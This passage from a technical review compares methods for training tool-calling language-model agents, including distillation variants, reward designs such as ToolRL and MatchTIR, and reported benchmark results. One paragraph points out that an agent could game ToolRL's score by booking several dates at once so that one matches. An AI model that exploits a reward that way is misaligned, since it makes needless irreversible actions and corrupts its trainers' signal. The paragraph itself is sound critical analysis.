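Across eight students and three benchmarks, the gain was always between 3.6 and 5.5 points. The students also wrote shorter reasoning, finished in fewer steps and matched the teacher's reasoning more often. Liu and colleagues write that small students benefit most, but the GPT-2 students gained nearly the same amount at every size.

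It's unclear what produces these gains. Both losses are sums rather than averages, and both have a weight of 1, so adding them gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoT}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{Act}}=\sum_t (m^r_t+m^a_t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which is the ordinary token-level loss with observations masked. In the flight example, the calls would still have 7.5% of the weight.

Liu and colleagues deny that the two are equivalent. They say the action loss compares probabilities only over a vocabulary of action tokens, and the reasoning loss only over a separate vocabulary of reasoning tokens. That would change the loss, because the student would no longer be penalized for putting probability on reasoning words in the middle of an action. But the equations for the two losses don't include this restriction, and it's hard to see how the vocabularies could be separate when "tray" appears in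 both the reasoning and the action of their example. They also describe the method as projecting gradients onto separate subspaces, but their published algorithm adds the losses and takes an ordinary gradient step.

Two ablations on ALFWorld, with a 340-million-parameter student, bear on the question:

| Supervision | Success, first ablation | Success, second ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Both spans, equal weights | 56.3% | 56.3% |
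| Reasoning at half the weight of actions | – | 55.8% |
| Reasoning at twice the weight of actions | – | 56.1% |
| Reasoning only | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| Actions only | 49.5% | 52.7% |
| Flat loss without spans | 48.2% | – |
| Token-level baseline | – | 52.1% |
| Randomly placed spans | 45.9% | – |

Changing the relative weight of reasoning and actions by a factor of four moves success by at most half a point, so their balance doesn't explain the gain. Removing the segmentation lowers success by 8.1 points, which is surprising if the flat loss is the same sum. The flat loss even does worse than supervising either span alone, so something else must differ between the two versions. It could be the restricted vocabularies or the order of the training data, since the full method presents demonstrations from simple to complex and token-level distillation normally doesn't.

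Supervising only the actions also gives different results in the two ablations, 49.5% in one and 52.7% in the other. This gap is nearly as large as the method's gain over the baseline, though the second ablation holds the total weight fixed, which may account for some of it. In both ablations, supervising reasoning and actions together works best, and supervising only the reasoning works better than supervising only the actions.

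### PACT

PACT, from June 2026, does normalize the spans separately. At training step $s$, its imitation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_t\left[\frac{m^r_t(s)}{\sum_j m^r_j(s)}+\lambda_a(s)\,\frac{m^a_t}{\sum_j m^a_j}\right]\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

where the sums run over all demonstrations in the batch. The weight $\lambda_a$ falls from 0.8 towards 0.2 during training, but every token of every call remains supervised. At the start, calls have 44% of the weight (0.8 of 1.8), almost the same as under ActFocus.

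Du and colleagues instead shrink the reasoning mask during training. They divide the reasoning in each turn into chunks, such as restating the task, choosing a tool and finding the values of its arguments. In the first fifth of training, they supervise every chunk that comes before any draft of the call. Over the next three fifths, they supervise at most the first three chunks, then the first two, then only the first. In the last fifth, they supervise none. Unsupervised reasoning stays in the context, so the model still learns to predict the expert's call from the expert's reasoning.

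Shortening the prefix has the odd effect of giving each remaining reasoning token more weight, because the reasoning loss is an average. Suppose that 70% of the way through training, only 74 of the 370 reasoning tokens in the flight demonstration are still supervised. Each then counts five times as much as it did at the start. If $\lambda_a$ falls steadily over the whole of training, it is 0.38 by then, and the reasoning's share of the weight has risen from 56% to 72%. That share drops to zero only when the last chunk is removed.

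The weight on calls falls because an expert's call may be only one of several valid ones. If a travel agent has to look up five independent facts before booking, it can do so in 120 orders, but the demonstration shows only one. Cross-entropy rewards only the recorded call, so at the first step, training makes the other four valid first calls less likely. Different tools may also return the same fact, and the same tool may accept different arguments. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin et al., 2026) gives an example in which the reference call for a retweet has no arguments, while the agent's call included the tweet's ID and worked just as well. Copying one valid option is useful early in training, when the model can barely write a valid call, but later it mostly discourages the other valid options.

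Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate complete expert trajectories lowered its average score on three tool-use benchmarks from 25.9 to 22.7. PACT raised the score to 35.8, compared with 32.7 for the best baseline, a reinforcement-learning method called MatchTIR.

Most of that improvement can't be credited to the separated loss, because PACT adds it to reinforcement learning with a coefficient of only 0.1. PACT also changes the reinforcement learning itself. The agent makes its attempts without seeing the demonstration, but PACT includes the demonstration in the context when computing the probability ratios for the update. With this change, adding the imitation loss raised the score on the FTRL benchmark from 31.85 to 33.21. Without the change, adding the same loss lowered the score from 31.60 to 30.18, though it helped slightly on BFCL.

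FTRL consists of automatically built tool environments, and its score combines the share of sub-questions solved with the share of tool calls that solved one. The next table shows what happened when Du and colleagues varied the imitation loss and kept the modified reinforcement learning:

| Imitation loss | FTRL score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.85 |
| Calls only | 27.69 |
| Reasoning only | 31.22 |
| Both, with the reasoning prefix at full length throughout | 30.60 |
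| Both, with a constant weight on calls | 32.82 |
| Both, with calls gradually cut short | 28.83 |
| Both, full schedule | 33.21 |

Imitating only the calls was 4 points worse than not imitating at all. This suggests that the shortage of call tokens wasn't the main problem, since a loss made up entirely of call tokens should have fixed it. The model may have done poorly because it learned to predict each call from the expert's reasoning without learning to write such reasoning itself, which it has to do at test time.

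The schedule for reasoning matters more than the schedule for calls. Shortening the reasoning prefix added 2.6 points, while lowering the weight on calls added only 0.4, too small a gain to mean much when each score comes from one evaluation run. Keeping the calls whole added 4.4 points, probably because leaving a call's last arguments out of the loss trains the model poorly to write calls that execute. No variant changes only the normalization while keeping the schedules, so these experiments don't test whether separate averages are better than one average.

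### Supervising only what comes after the mistake

PACT still trains on complete expert trajectories, including parts the student could already do in its own way. *DART-SD* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) instead finds the point where a student's failed attempt went wrong and supervises only a corrected continuation.

To find this point, the method first runs a teacher on the task several times. It describes each stage of a run by the set of facts collected so far and the useless calls made since the last new fact. The five lookups from the travel example have 120 orders but only 32 possible sets of facts, so runs that make the lookups in different orders often reach the same states. The method can then treat an unusual order as harmless.

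They replay the student's failed attempt through these states. Let $h_t$ be 1 if the attempt's state after step $t$ matches a state from a successful teacher run, and 0 if it doesn't. The breakpoint is the first step at which the match is lost:

$$t^*=\min\{t: h_{t-1}=1,\ h_t=0\}$$

After a step that found a new fact, the attempt matches if it has all the facts of some successful teacher state. After a useless call, it matches if a successful teacher also made that many useless calls at the corresponding point.

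In DART-SD, a generator with access to the teacher's runs then writes a new continuation from just before the breakpoint. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the teacher only scores what the student wrote. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the agent's turns after the breakpoint, with earlier turns, observations and the final answer masked out. Reasoning and tool-call tokens in the supervised turns have equal weight, so DART-SD selects which turns to train on rather than which kinds of token.

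In the flight example, the breakpoint would ideally fall at the booking, so that the generator rewrites the second turn with the right date and the correct search gets no gradient. This happens if the wrong booking counts as a useless call and no successful teacher run had a useless call at that point. But if the booking confirmation counts as a new fact, the attempt still matches the successful teacher runs because it has the same flight list. When an attempt fails while still matching, Xu and colleagues put the correction at the end, so the student would learn how to recover from a wrong booking but not how to avoid one. The method seems better suited to collecting facts than to taking actions that are hard to undo.

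Xu and colleagues report that DART-SD outperformed supervised and reinforcement-learning baselines on five benchmarks at two model sizes, and made fewer redundant tool calls.

### How reinforcement learning can break the format of a call

Demonstrations can also keep tool calls well formed during reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and gave a reward of 1 only if both the final state and the sequence of calls were correct. With GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate fell from 3.5% to zero.

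They traced the collapse to a few control tokens, mainly the tag that opens a tool call and the marker that ends a turn. At first, the model either wrote a complete call or answered in ordinary text. As training went on, stray tags appeared in its text answers. Eventually most outputs were just an opening tag followed by the end-of-turn marker, with no tool name or arguments.

The collapsed model could apparently still use tools. On ACEBench, a different benchmark, it scored zero when it had to write calls in the format used in training, but 24.8% when it had to use another format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. The damage therefore seems to lie in a few tokens that start or end a call, and a scheme that treats the call as a single unit could easily miss it.

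Hao and colleagues compared several ways to add supervision. Two of them added it during reinforcement learning. The first replaced one of eight attempts with a correct trajectory, and the second gave the model hints in two of the eight. Both failed, with final success rates of 1.5% and 0%. The added trajectories did not come from the model's normal behaviour, and training on them pushed the model away from its starting point faster than standard reinforcement learning did.

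Interleaving worked better. After a stretch of reinforcement learning, they collect the tasks on which every attempt failed, fine-tune the model on the correct solutions, and then return to reinforcement learning. Each correct solution has its tags in the right places, so the fine-tuning can restore the format before malformed calls take over. A second version adds written analyses of the model's attempts, produced by another language model. The table gives average scores in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

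| Training | BFCL | ACEBench, same call format | ACEBench, new call format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Supervised only | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Interleaved | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Interleaved, with written analyses | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Much of the gain on BFCL comes from the demonstrations, because interleaving adds only about 3 points over supervised training alone. Interleaving added about the same amount for the other model, Qwen3-1.7B, which went from 20% to 23.3%. That model still collapsed to a final score of zero when it had a single round of supervised training before GRPO. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a format mismatch, since the reinforcement learning prompts contained an empty reasoning block that the demonstrations lacked.

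The learning rate may also explain some of interleaving's advantage. The supervised steps used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement-learning steps, and their benefit shrank when they used the lower rate. Methods that mix supervision into reinforcement learning have to use one rate for both.

Every trained version did worse on ACEBench than the untrained model, in both formats. Interleaving cut the score in the new format from 26.0% to 8.8%, and supervised training alone cut it to zero, which suggests that the model had learned one way of writing calls and could no longer use another. The written analyses made the drop smaller, possibly because they explain why a call is right as well as showing its exact form. The models were small and trained on 300 tasks, so the drop may be larger than it would be for a big model trained on many formats.

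Giving call spans more weight could make this kind of overfitting worse. A call's span typically includes tags, brackets and argument names as well as the decisions the call expresses, so a separately normalized loss raises the weight on all of them. In the flight demonstration, the date is only 4 of the 30 call tokens, and the format requires many of the others.

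## Letting a teacher judge only the student's actions

On-policy distillation trains the student less on brackets and tags than imitation does. The student writes the call itself, and the advantage is close to zero for any token to which both models assign about the same probability. Most of the signal should therefore come from tokens where the probabilities differ, such as a wrong date. But whether the teacher assigns a bad call a lower probability than the student does depends on the context the teacher is given before scoring.

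### Two choices in a single turn

In the second turn of the flight example, the student writes 280 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token booking for the wrong date, and the teacher then scores what it wrote. A developer can choose which of the 300 tokens enter the loss, and also what the teacher has in its context when it scores them. The general form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid \tilde c_t)\big)\right]$$

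where $S$ is the set of tokens in the loss and $\tilde c_t$ is the teacher's context. In standard distillation, $S$ contains everything the student wrote, and $\tilde c_t$ is the same as the student's context $c_t$. Muted Distillation, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes both. It keeps only the visible output in $S$, meaning everything after the thought, and it replaces every thought in the teacher's context with an empty block, including thoughts from earlier turns. The student still reads its own thoughts and conditions on them.

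A developer can drop the thought from the loss and still let the teacher read it. Separating these two choices makes it possible to test whether the trouble comes from the number of thought tokens or from their influence on the teacher.

Training can be made faster without changing the balance between thoughts and actions in the loss. In *Act First, Reason Later*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning took up 81–95% of the time a 1.7-billion-parameter student spent on each turn. In their method, the student acts without reasoning while it collects experience. It separately writes full responses for the same situations, and the teacher scores these token by token as usual. Training ran 1.8 to 4.9 times faster on average, depending on the benchmark, and success rates mostly matched or exceeded those of standard distillation.

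### How much of an update goes to the thought

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on two kinds of office work. In OfficeQA Pro, the agent answers questions by searching about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins with shell commands. In SpreadsheetBench, it writes a program that carries out a request from an Excel help forum, and the program has to work on several versions of the workbook.

Standard distillation made the student wordier. On OfficeQA Pro, the 4-billion-parameter student went from 24,400 output tokens per attempt to 36,000, although the teacher used only 19,900. The growth came from tokens on which the two models already agreed, which rose from 157 to 271 per turn, while those on which they clearly differed stayed near 100 per thought. Tokens on which the models agree produce almost no gradient, so the loss does almost nothing to reduce their number.

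The teacher may also encourage longer thoughts. When Zhang and colleagues had it continue the beginning of a student's thought, the total thought was longer when the teacher had read more of the student's text. The teacher also put about twice as much probability on words such as "wait" and "hmm".

To measure how the thought affects learning about actions, they computed the gradient separately for the thought and the visible output in 630 turns written by the untrained student. Thoughts made up 79% of the tokens. Their gradient was larger than that of the visible output in 93% of the turns, by a median factor of 5.5, so the gradient was even more imbalanced than the token count.

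The gradients for the thought and the actions were almost orthogonal, with a median cosine of 0.007 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). The thought's gradient therefore doesn't cancel the actions' gradient. In plain gradient descent, adding an orthogonal vector wouldn't shorten the step in the direction that improves the actions, apart from the effect of averaging over more tokens.

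But Zhang and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. If both gradients are spread over the same parameters, adding one that is 5.5 times as large cuts the other's contribution to a step by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+5.5^2}$, or 5.6. This is a rough estimate, and they caution that they measured single-turn gradients rather than Adam updates. Still, the gradient sizes are more direct evidence of dilution than a count of tokens.

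### Why masking the thought was not enough

If the thought's large gradient were the main problem, removing the thought from the loss should have raised accuracy. The table shows the percentage of the 4-billion-parameter student's attempts that succeeded after training. Before training, the student scored 13.2% on OfficeQA Pro and 30.9% on SpreadsheetBench.

| Tokens in the loss | Teacher reads the thought? | OfficeQA Pro | SpreadsheetBench |
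|---|---|---|---|
| Thought and visible output (standard) | yes | 35.0 | 55.5 |
| Visible output | yes | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| Command only | yes | 28.8 | 55.2 |
| Thought only | yes | 30.9 | 57.9 |
| Visible output (Muted Distillation) | no | 37.7 | 60.3 |
| Command only | no | 33.6 | 50.3 |

Masking the thought from the loss lowered accuracy by 3 points on OfficeQA Pro and left it unchanged on SpreadsheetBench. With the same tokens in the loss, hiding the thought from the teacher raised accuracy by 5.7 points on OfficeQA Pro and 4.8 points on SpreadsheetBench.

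Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher corrects an action less strongly once it has read the reasoning for it. At the start of the visible output, the divergence is about 0.10 per token when the teacher sees the reasoning, compared with 0.35 when the reasoning is hidden. Masking can't make up for that, because even if it made the flight booking count five times as much, the wrong date's advantage would only go from −0.12 to −0.6, while hiding the reasoning takes it to −2.9.

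Masking thoughts also discards what the student learns from the teacher's scores on them, which seems to be a lot. Computing the loss only on thoughts, not commands, more than doubled the score on OfficeQA Pro and beat standard distillation on SpreadsheetBench. This makes sense if many bad commands come from bad reasoning. In the flight example, the teacher can best correct the date where the student first writes it, in the thought. Masking the thought removes that correction and leaves only the weak one at the booking.

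One of the gradient measurements fits the explanation less well. Over the whole visible output, hiding the thought made the gradient only 16% longer at the median, and the gradients with and without the thought had a cosine of 0.83, so the much larger divergence at the start of the output doesn't carry over to the whole update. The gain could come from those first few tokens, from the remaining difference in direction, or from an effect that builds up during training. Under Muted Distillation, the overlap between the two models' 16 most probable tokens rose from 56.3% to 64.5% on the visible output of OfficeQA Pro, while under standard distillation it rose only from 57.6% to 58.4%. Zhang and colleagues measured each method's overlap with that method's own teacher context, so the two results aren't fully comparable.

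The student's visible output can include prose before the command, so it isn't always just a tool call. With the thought hidden, training on the command alone, the strictest form of tool-call-level supervision in these experiments, scored 4 points lower on OfficeQA Pro and 10 points lower on SpreadsheetBench than training on both the command and the prose. When only the command was in the loss, hiding the thought lowered the SpreadsheetBench score from 55.2% to 50.3%. Muted students also move much of their explanation from the thought into the prose, where the teacher reads and scores it, so Muted Distillation still supervises some reasoning.

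Replacing the student's thought with some other context for the teacher also isn't enough. When the teacher wrote its own thought before scoring the visible output, the student reached only 25.1% and 49.8%, the worst result on both benchmarks. Deleting the thought from the student's own context and applying the loss to the command didn't work well either, at 32.4% and 52.1%.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. OfficeQA Pro has 133 test questions with eight attempts at each, so a single score has a standard error between about 1.5 and 4 points, depending on how consistently the student answers each question. Muted Distillation's 2.7-point lead over standard distillation on this benchmark is weak evidence by itself. Its 4.8-point lead on SpreadsheetBench's 400 tasks is stronger evidence, though it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

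The saving in tokens is much clearer. Students trained with Muted Distillation used 57% fewer output tokens than those trained with standard distillation on OfficeQA Pro and 53% fewer on SpreadsheetBench. Successful attempts at the same tasks were also about half as long, so the students didn't save tokens just by giving up sooner.

### Larger students

Results for larger students depend on when training stops. The next table gives success rates in percent, with standard distillation on the left of each arrow and Muted Distillation on the right.

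| Student | OfficeQA Pro, best | OfficeQA Pro, final | SpreadsheetBench, best | SpreadsheetBench, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 35.2 → 39.1 | 35.0 → 37.7 | 57.4 → 61.3 | 55.5 → 60.3 |
| 9B | 39.1 → 40.2 | 38.9 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 66.9 | 62.8 → 65.3 |
| 27B | 50.5 → 53.9 | 46.6 → 42.7 | 76.5 → 78.8 | 74.3 → 78.8 |

On SpreadsheetBench, Muted Distillation is ahead of standard distillation at every student size, but on OfficeQA Pro the two larger students finish almost 4 points behind it. The 27-billion-parameter student peaked after 20 of 139 steps and then lost 11 points. Its best score is higher than the teacher's 50.9%, but Zhang and colleagues picked the best checkpoints by their scores on the test questions, so those scores are higher than the checkpoints would get on new questions.

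The 9-billion-parameter student also scored slightly lower on JobBench, a third benchmark, in which agents write professional documents (0.385 against 0.403). The confidence intervals overlap, and the smaller student scored the same with both methods.

This may be because a stronger student has better reasons for its actions, which the muted teacher can't see. If the flight agent works out in its thought that the customer's return date rules out the cheapest flight, a teacher without that thought may penalize the agent for booking a more expensive one. In about 10% of the 630 turns, the gradient for the visible output pointed in opposing directions depending on whether the teacher read the thought. Zhang and colleagues say that the teacher's judgment depends on the student's reasoning in these cases, and that their method deliberately gives up that part of the judgment. They measured only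 the smallest student, so their results don't show whether such cases are more common in larger ones.

Adding a task reward doesn't reliably fix this either. Zhang and colleagues combined Muted Distillation with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The combination scored 64.6% on SpreadsheetBench, compared with 57.7% for the reward alone. On OfficeQA Pro, it scored 40.6%, below the 42.4% for the reward alone. On a harder version with new questions, it scored 9.6%, well below either method by itself. The runs with a reward used eight times as many attempts per step as the runs with distillation alone.

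### Checking a call before it executes

In all of these variants, the teacher scores each call after it has executed. By the time the teacher lowers the probability of the wrong date, the booking exists, and the student has to deal with it for the rest of the attempt. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead has the teacher decide before the call executes.

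The student proposes up to 128 tokens at a time, and the teacher checks them in order. The teacher accepts each token that ranks among its own top three predictions for that position. At the first token that fails, the teacher substitutes its most probable token and discards the rest, and the student continues from there. The system executes a tool call only after the teacher has checked the whole turn, including the reasoning. The tool's response then enters the context but is excluded from the loss.

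The loss is a standard divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions, with the teacher as the first argument. It covers every token of the checked turns and weights reasoning and call tokens equally. Persistent Teacher Anchoring therefore changes which calls the student learns from, but not their share of the loss.

The check is lenient. If the student's reasoning has already reached the wrong date, a teacher that has read this reasoning may give the date a probability of 0.8, and the booking passes. The teacher has a better chance of catching the mistake in the reasoning itself, provided the wrong date isn't among its top three candidates at that point.

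Park and colleagues used this method to prepare two small students for reinforcement learning: a 1.7-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search tool, and a 2-billion-parameter model that answered questions about high-resolution images with a tool that zooms in on a region. Each student had a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over four search benchmarks and three image benchmarks. "Best of four" counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right.

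| Training | Search, mean | Search, best of four | Images, mean | Images, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 68.1 |
| Standard distillation first | 23.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 | 67.2 |
| Persistent Teacher Anchoring first | 24.5 | 34.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 |

The gains over standard distillation are 2.5 and 2.8 points for the best of four attempts. The gains over reinforcement learning alone are only 1.9 points in both settings, because standard distillation did slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone. The largest gain on a search benchmark was on Musique, where each question requires several linked searches and an early mistake affects everything after it.

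The statistical support is mixed. Park and colleagues did one training run per setting and found three of seven benchmark differences significant at the 1% level. One of the three is on HRBench8K, an image benchmark. They count 800 questions in it, but every published score for it is consistent with 200 questions attempted four times each. With 200 questions, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.18. The other two differences are on search benchmarks with thousands of questions.

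The most relevant result for tool calls comes from an ablation on the image tasks, before reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues stopped the teacher from replacing tokens inside tool calls, so the student's original call reached the tool, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The mean score across the three benchmarks was 58.7% for the untrained model, 57.8% for standard distillation, 61.0% for the full method, and 51.2% for the method without replacements inside calls. Those replacements made up only 0.82% of the tokens in the checked turns, but without them, training lowered the model's score by 7.5 percentage points.

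That percentage understates the intervention. The teacher changed 85% of the image calls, typically replacing five tokens out of about 58. These calls contain the coordinates of a region, so changing a single digit can determine whether the tool zooms in on the relevant object. In the search tasks, where many different queries would work, the teacher changed only 9% of calls, and Park and colleagues don't report the ablation for those tasks.

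It's also unclear why the ablated version does worse than standard distillation, which executes uncorrected calls as well. The teacher's corrections to the reasoning may no longer match the student's uncorrected coordinates, so that the student trains on turns neither model would have produced. If so, the ablation overstates how much the corrections themselves contribute. It still shows that checking the reasoning and delaying the call isn't enough.

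This approach has two drawbacks. The teacher has to run during generation. It makes about 109 checks per attempt early in training and 77 later, as the student's proposals pass more often. The student also never sees the consequences of calls that the teacher rejected, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes before reinforcement learning begins. Park and colleagues didn't test recovery separately.

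### Relying less on the teacher after a wrong call

A developer can also let the student make mistakes and reduce the teacher's influence afterwards. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces this method for small models that solve math, science and coding problems with a Python interpreter.

In ordinary text, a student drifts away from the teacher one token at a time, but a failed tool call can insert a long error message into the context at once. A weak student often responds with another bad call. After several bad calls, the teacher is scoring tokens in a situation that a competent model rarely gets into. In 800 sampled trajectories, the gap between student and teacher grew sharply as errors accumulated, and the teacher's own predictions became more uncertain. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) raises the same concern about early errors, and argues for deciding at each turn whether to apply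 the teacher's signal and how far to trust it.

Zhong and colleagues also try to prove that the gap must jump after an error, but their proof uses an upper bound on how far a tool's response can shift the predictions as if it were a lower bound. The support for their method therefore comes from the experiments.

SOD measures the gap at each step $k$ (one model response between tool results) by the average absolute log-ratio over its $n_k$ tokens:

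$$d_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{step }k}\big|\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)\big|$$

The first step has a weight of 1. For a later step, Zhong and colleagues divide each gap by the next one, multiply these ratios together up to that step, and cap the result. All the intermediate gaps cancel, which leaves

$$w_k=\min\left(\frac{d_1+\epsilon}{d_k+\epsilon},\ 1+\delta\right)$$

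Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\delta$ is 0.2, so the weight depends only on the first step and the current one. If the gaps in three successive steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.25, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.8. The distillation signal drops to a quarter of its initial strength after the error and mostly returns once the student recovers.

The weight times the gap equals $d_1$ whenever the limit doesn't apply. SOD therefore scales each step so that its average signal per token is at most negligibly larger than in the first step. All tokens within a step share the weight, so reasoning tokens still outnumber call tokens by as much as before. The gap is also measured mostly on reasoning tokens. In the flight example, a strong disagreement over the four tokens of the date would be averaged with 296 other tokens.

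The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues combined distillation with GRPO, both in SOD and in the baseline. Averaged over four benchmarks, SOD scored 24.2% with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, compared with 20.0% for the baseline, and 43.0% with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, compared with 36.3%. (The improvement of 20.86% that they advertise is relative, and corresponds to 4.2 points.) The ablations use the larger student:

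| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO only | 25.4% |
| Standard distillation with GRPO | 36.3% |
| SOD with all weights set to 1 | 34.7% |
| No distillation after the first wrong call | 31.9% |
| Weights that shrink by 10% per step after the first wrong call | 37.1% |
| SOD without the upper limit on weights | 38.1% |
| SOD without GRPO | 40.8% |
| SOD | 43.0% |

The second and third rows should be the same method, since setting every weight to 1 turns SOD's loss into the baseline's. They differ by 1.6 points, which roughly indicates how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the method. SOD's lead of almost 7 points is well above that. Without GRPO, SOD scored 40.8% and standard distillation 33.8%, so the advantage doesn't depend on the reward either.

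Ignoring the teacher's scores after the first wrong call did worse than treating all steps alike, so those scores still contain useful information, even if they are less reliable. Removing the upper limit on the weights lowered performance by almost 5 points. Without the limit, a step on which the models nearly agree could get such a large weight that their small differences there would count as much as serious disagreements elsewhere.

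*Muted Distillation* treats a larger divergence on the student's actions as a stronger correction, while *SOD* treats it as a sign that the teacher has become unreliable. Both can be right, since a teacher should disagree with the step where the student first goes wrong, but may also disagree with later steps because the situation is unfamiliar. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish these cases, and *SOD* lowers the weight in both. Neither paper establishes how often the teacher's preferred action would have succeeded where the models disagreed, which would settle whether a correction deserves more or less weight. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) sets weights per turn but uses the outcome of the attempt to guide them.

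## Scoring each tool call by a reference, its execution or its alternatives

A developer can also score each call without a teacher by comparing it with a recorded correct call, checking what the tool returned, or looking at how other actions turned out in the same situation.

The flight example is a simple test for per-call scoring. Four attempts run the same correct search, and two of them then book the wrong date. Plain GRPO gives the search an advantage of −1 in both failures. A per-call score should be high for the search and low for the wrong booking, and training should then penalize the booking more than the search.

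### Partial marks for one call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score a call by how much of a reference call it reproduces. They split recorded dialogues into single steps, as ResT does, and give the model the earlier dialogue as context. The model then writes its reasoning and one or more calls. For a step with one reference call that has $n$ parameters, the correctness reward is

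$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}}+r_{\text{param}}+r_{\text{value}}}{2+n}-3$$

Here $r_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the right tool, and $r_{\text{param}}$ is the number of parameter names that the call and the reference share, divided by the number of distinct names in either. $r_{\text{value}}$ counts the parameter values that are identical to the reference. The reward runs from −3 to 3, and correct formatting adds 1. If a step has several calls, the method pairs them with the reference calls to get the highest total.

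Suppose the booking tool takes a flight number, a date and a passenger name, and the flight has the same number every day. A booking for the wrong date then has the right tool, the right parameter names and two of the three correct values, so it scores 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, or 2.8 with the formatting point. The right booking scores 4 with that point.

GRPO penalizes a useless ticket even when it scores as high as 2.8 out of 4, because it only uses score differences within a group. Two bookings at 4 and two at 2.8 get advantages of +1 and −1. The search is a separate training example on which all four responses score 4, so their advantages are 0. The penalty falls only on the booking turn, including the 280 reasoning tokens where the model got the date wrong.

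Partial marks matter more when the group contains a worse call. Suppose one response books the right date, two book the wrong date, and one uses an unrelated tool and scores −2. The two wrong-date calls score above average and each get an advantage of +0.39, so training makes them more likely. If only an exact match earned a reward, they would each get −0.58. Rewarding the wrong date may help early on, when the model still has to learn which tool to use, and the effect goes away once every response uses the right tool.

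Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples and tested on BFCL. Compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, accuracy was 5.5 points higher for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 11 points higher at 3 billion and 22 points higher at 7 billion. (At 7 billion, the supervised model did worse than the untrained one.) For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model there was no gain. None of these comparisons is with a trajectory-level reward. The closest is an ablation in which Qian and colleagues made the marks progressively stricter:

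| What earns a mark, BFCL accuracy in percent | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap in names, each correct value | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Exact set of names, each correct value | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| Exact tool names, all arguments correct together | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Everything correct at once | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

The partial marks gave the best results for all three models, but they probably don't explain the 9.5-point gap for the smallest one. Much of that gap comes from tasks where no tool fits and the model should decline to make a call. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 56% to 12%. It also fell to 25% or less under seven of the eight altered rewards that Qian and colleagues tried on this model, including one that just rewarded longer reasoning. The original result may be a lucky run, or this ability may be easily disrupted.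 The ablation is also weak evidence about long trajectories, since none of these models solved more than 6% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks under any version of the reward.

Any reference-based reward can reject a call that would have worked. ToolRL compares values exactly, so it marks "3 November" as wrong if the reference has "2026-11-03", even if the booking tool accepts both. The reward also doesn't depend on the tool. For example, a baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025), a paper on spatial reasoning, gives a call a reward of 1 if its name and arguments match the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, and never executes the call during training.

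An agent can also exploit ToolRL's score, because the formula doesn't penalize extra calls to the right tool in the same step. One that is unsure of the date could book three dates at once and still get the full score if one of them is right.

### Matching a whole trajectory

Splitting dialogues into steps means that the model always continues from a correct history. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, instead let the agent complete the whole task and then compare all its calls with all the reference calls. The similarity between the agent's call $i$ and reference call $j$ is

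$$S_{ij}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1+S^{\text{param}}_{ij}+S^{\text{value}}_{ij}}{2+n_j} & \text{if both use the same tool}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the terms for parameter names and values are the same as in ToolRL and $n_j$ is the number of parameters in the reference call. The similarity is 1 for the search and 0.8 for the wrong booking.

Paying out these similarities directly would reward an agent for making the same call over and over. The hard version of MatchTIR prevents this by pairing each reference call with at most one of the agent's calls. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. A paired call earns its similarity, and an unpaired one earns $-\lambda$, which is 0 in the main experiments. If the agent notices its mistake and books again, the result is:

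| Agent's call | Similarity to reference search | Similarity to reference booking | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Booking, wrong date | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Booking, right date | 0 | 1 | 1 |

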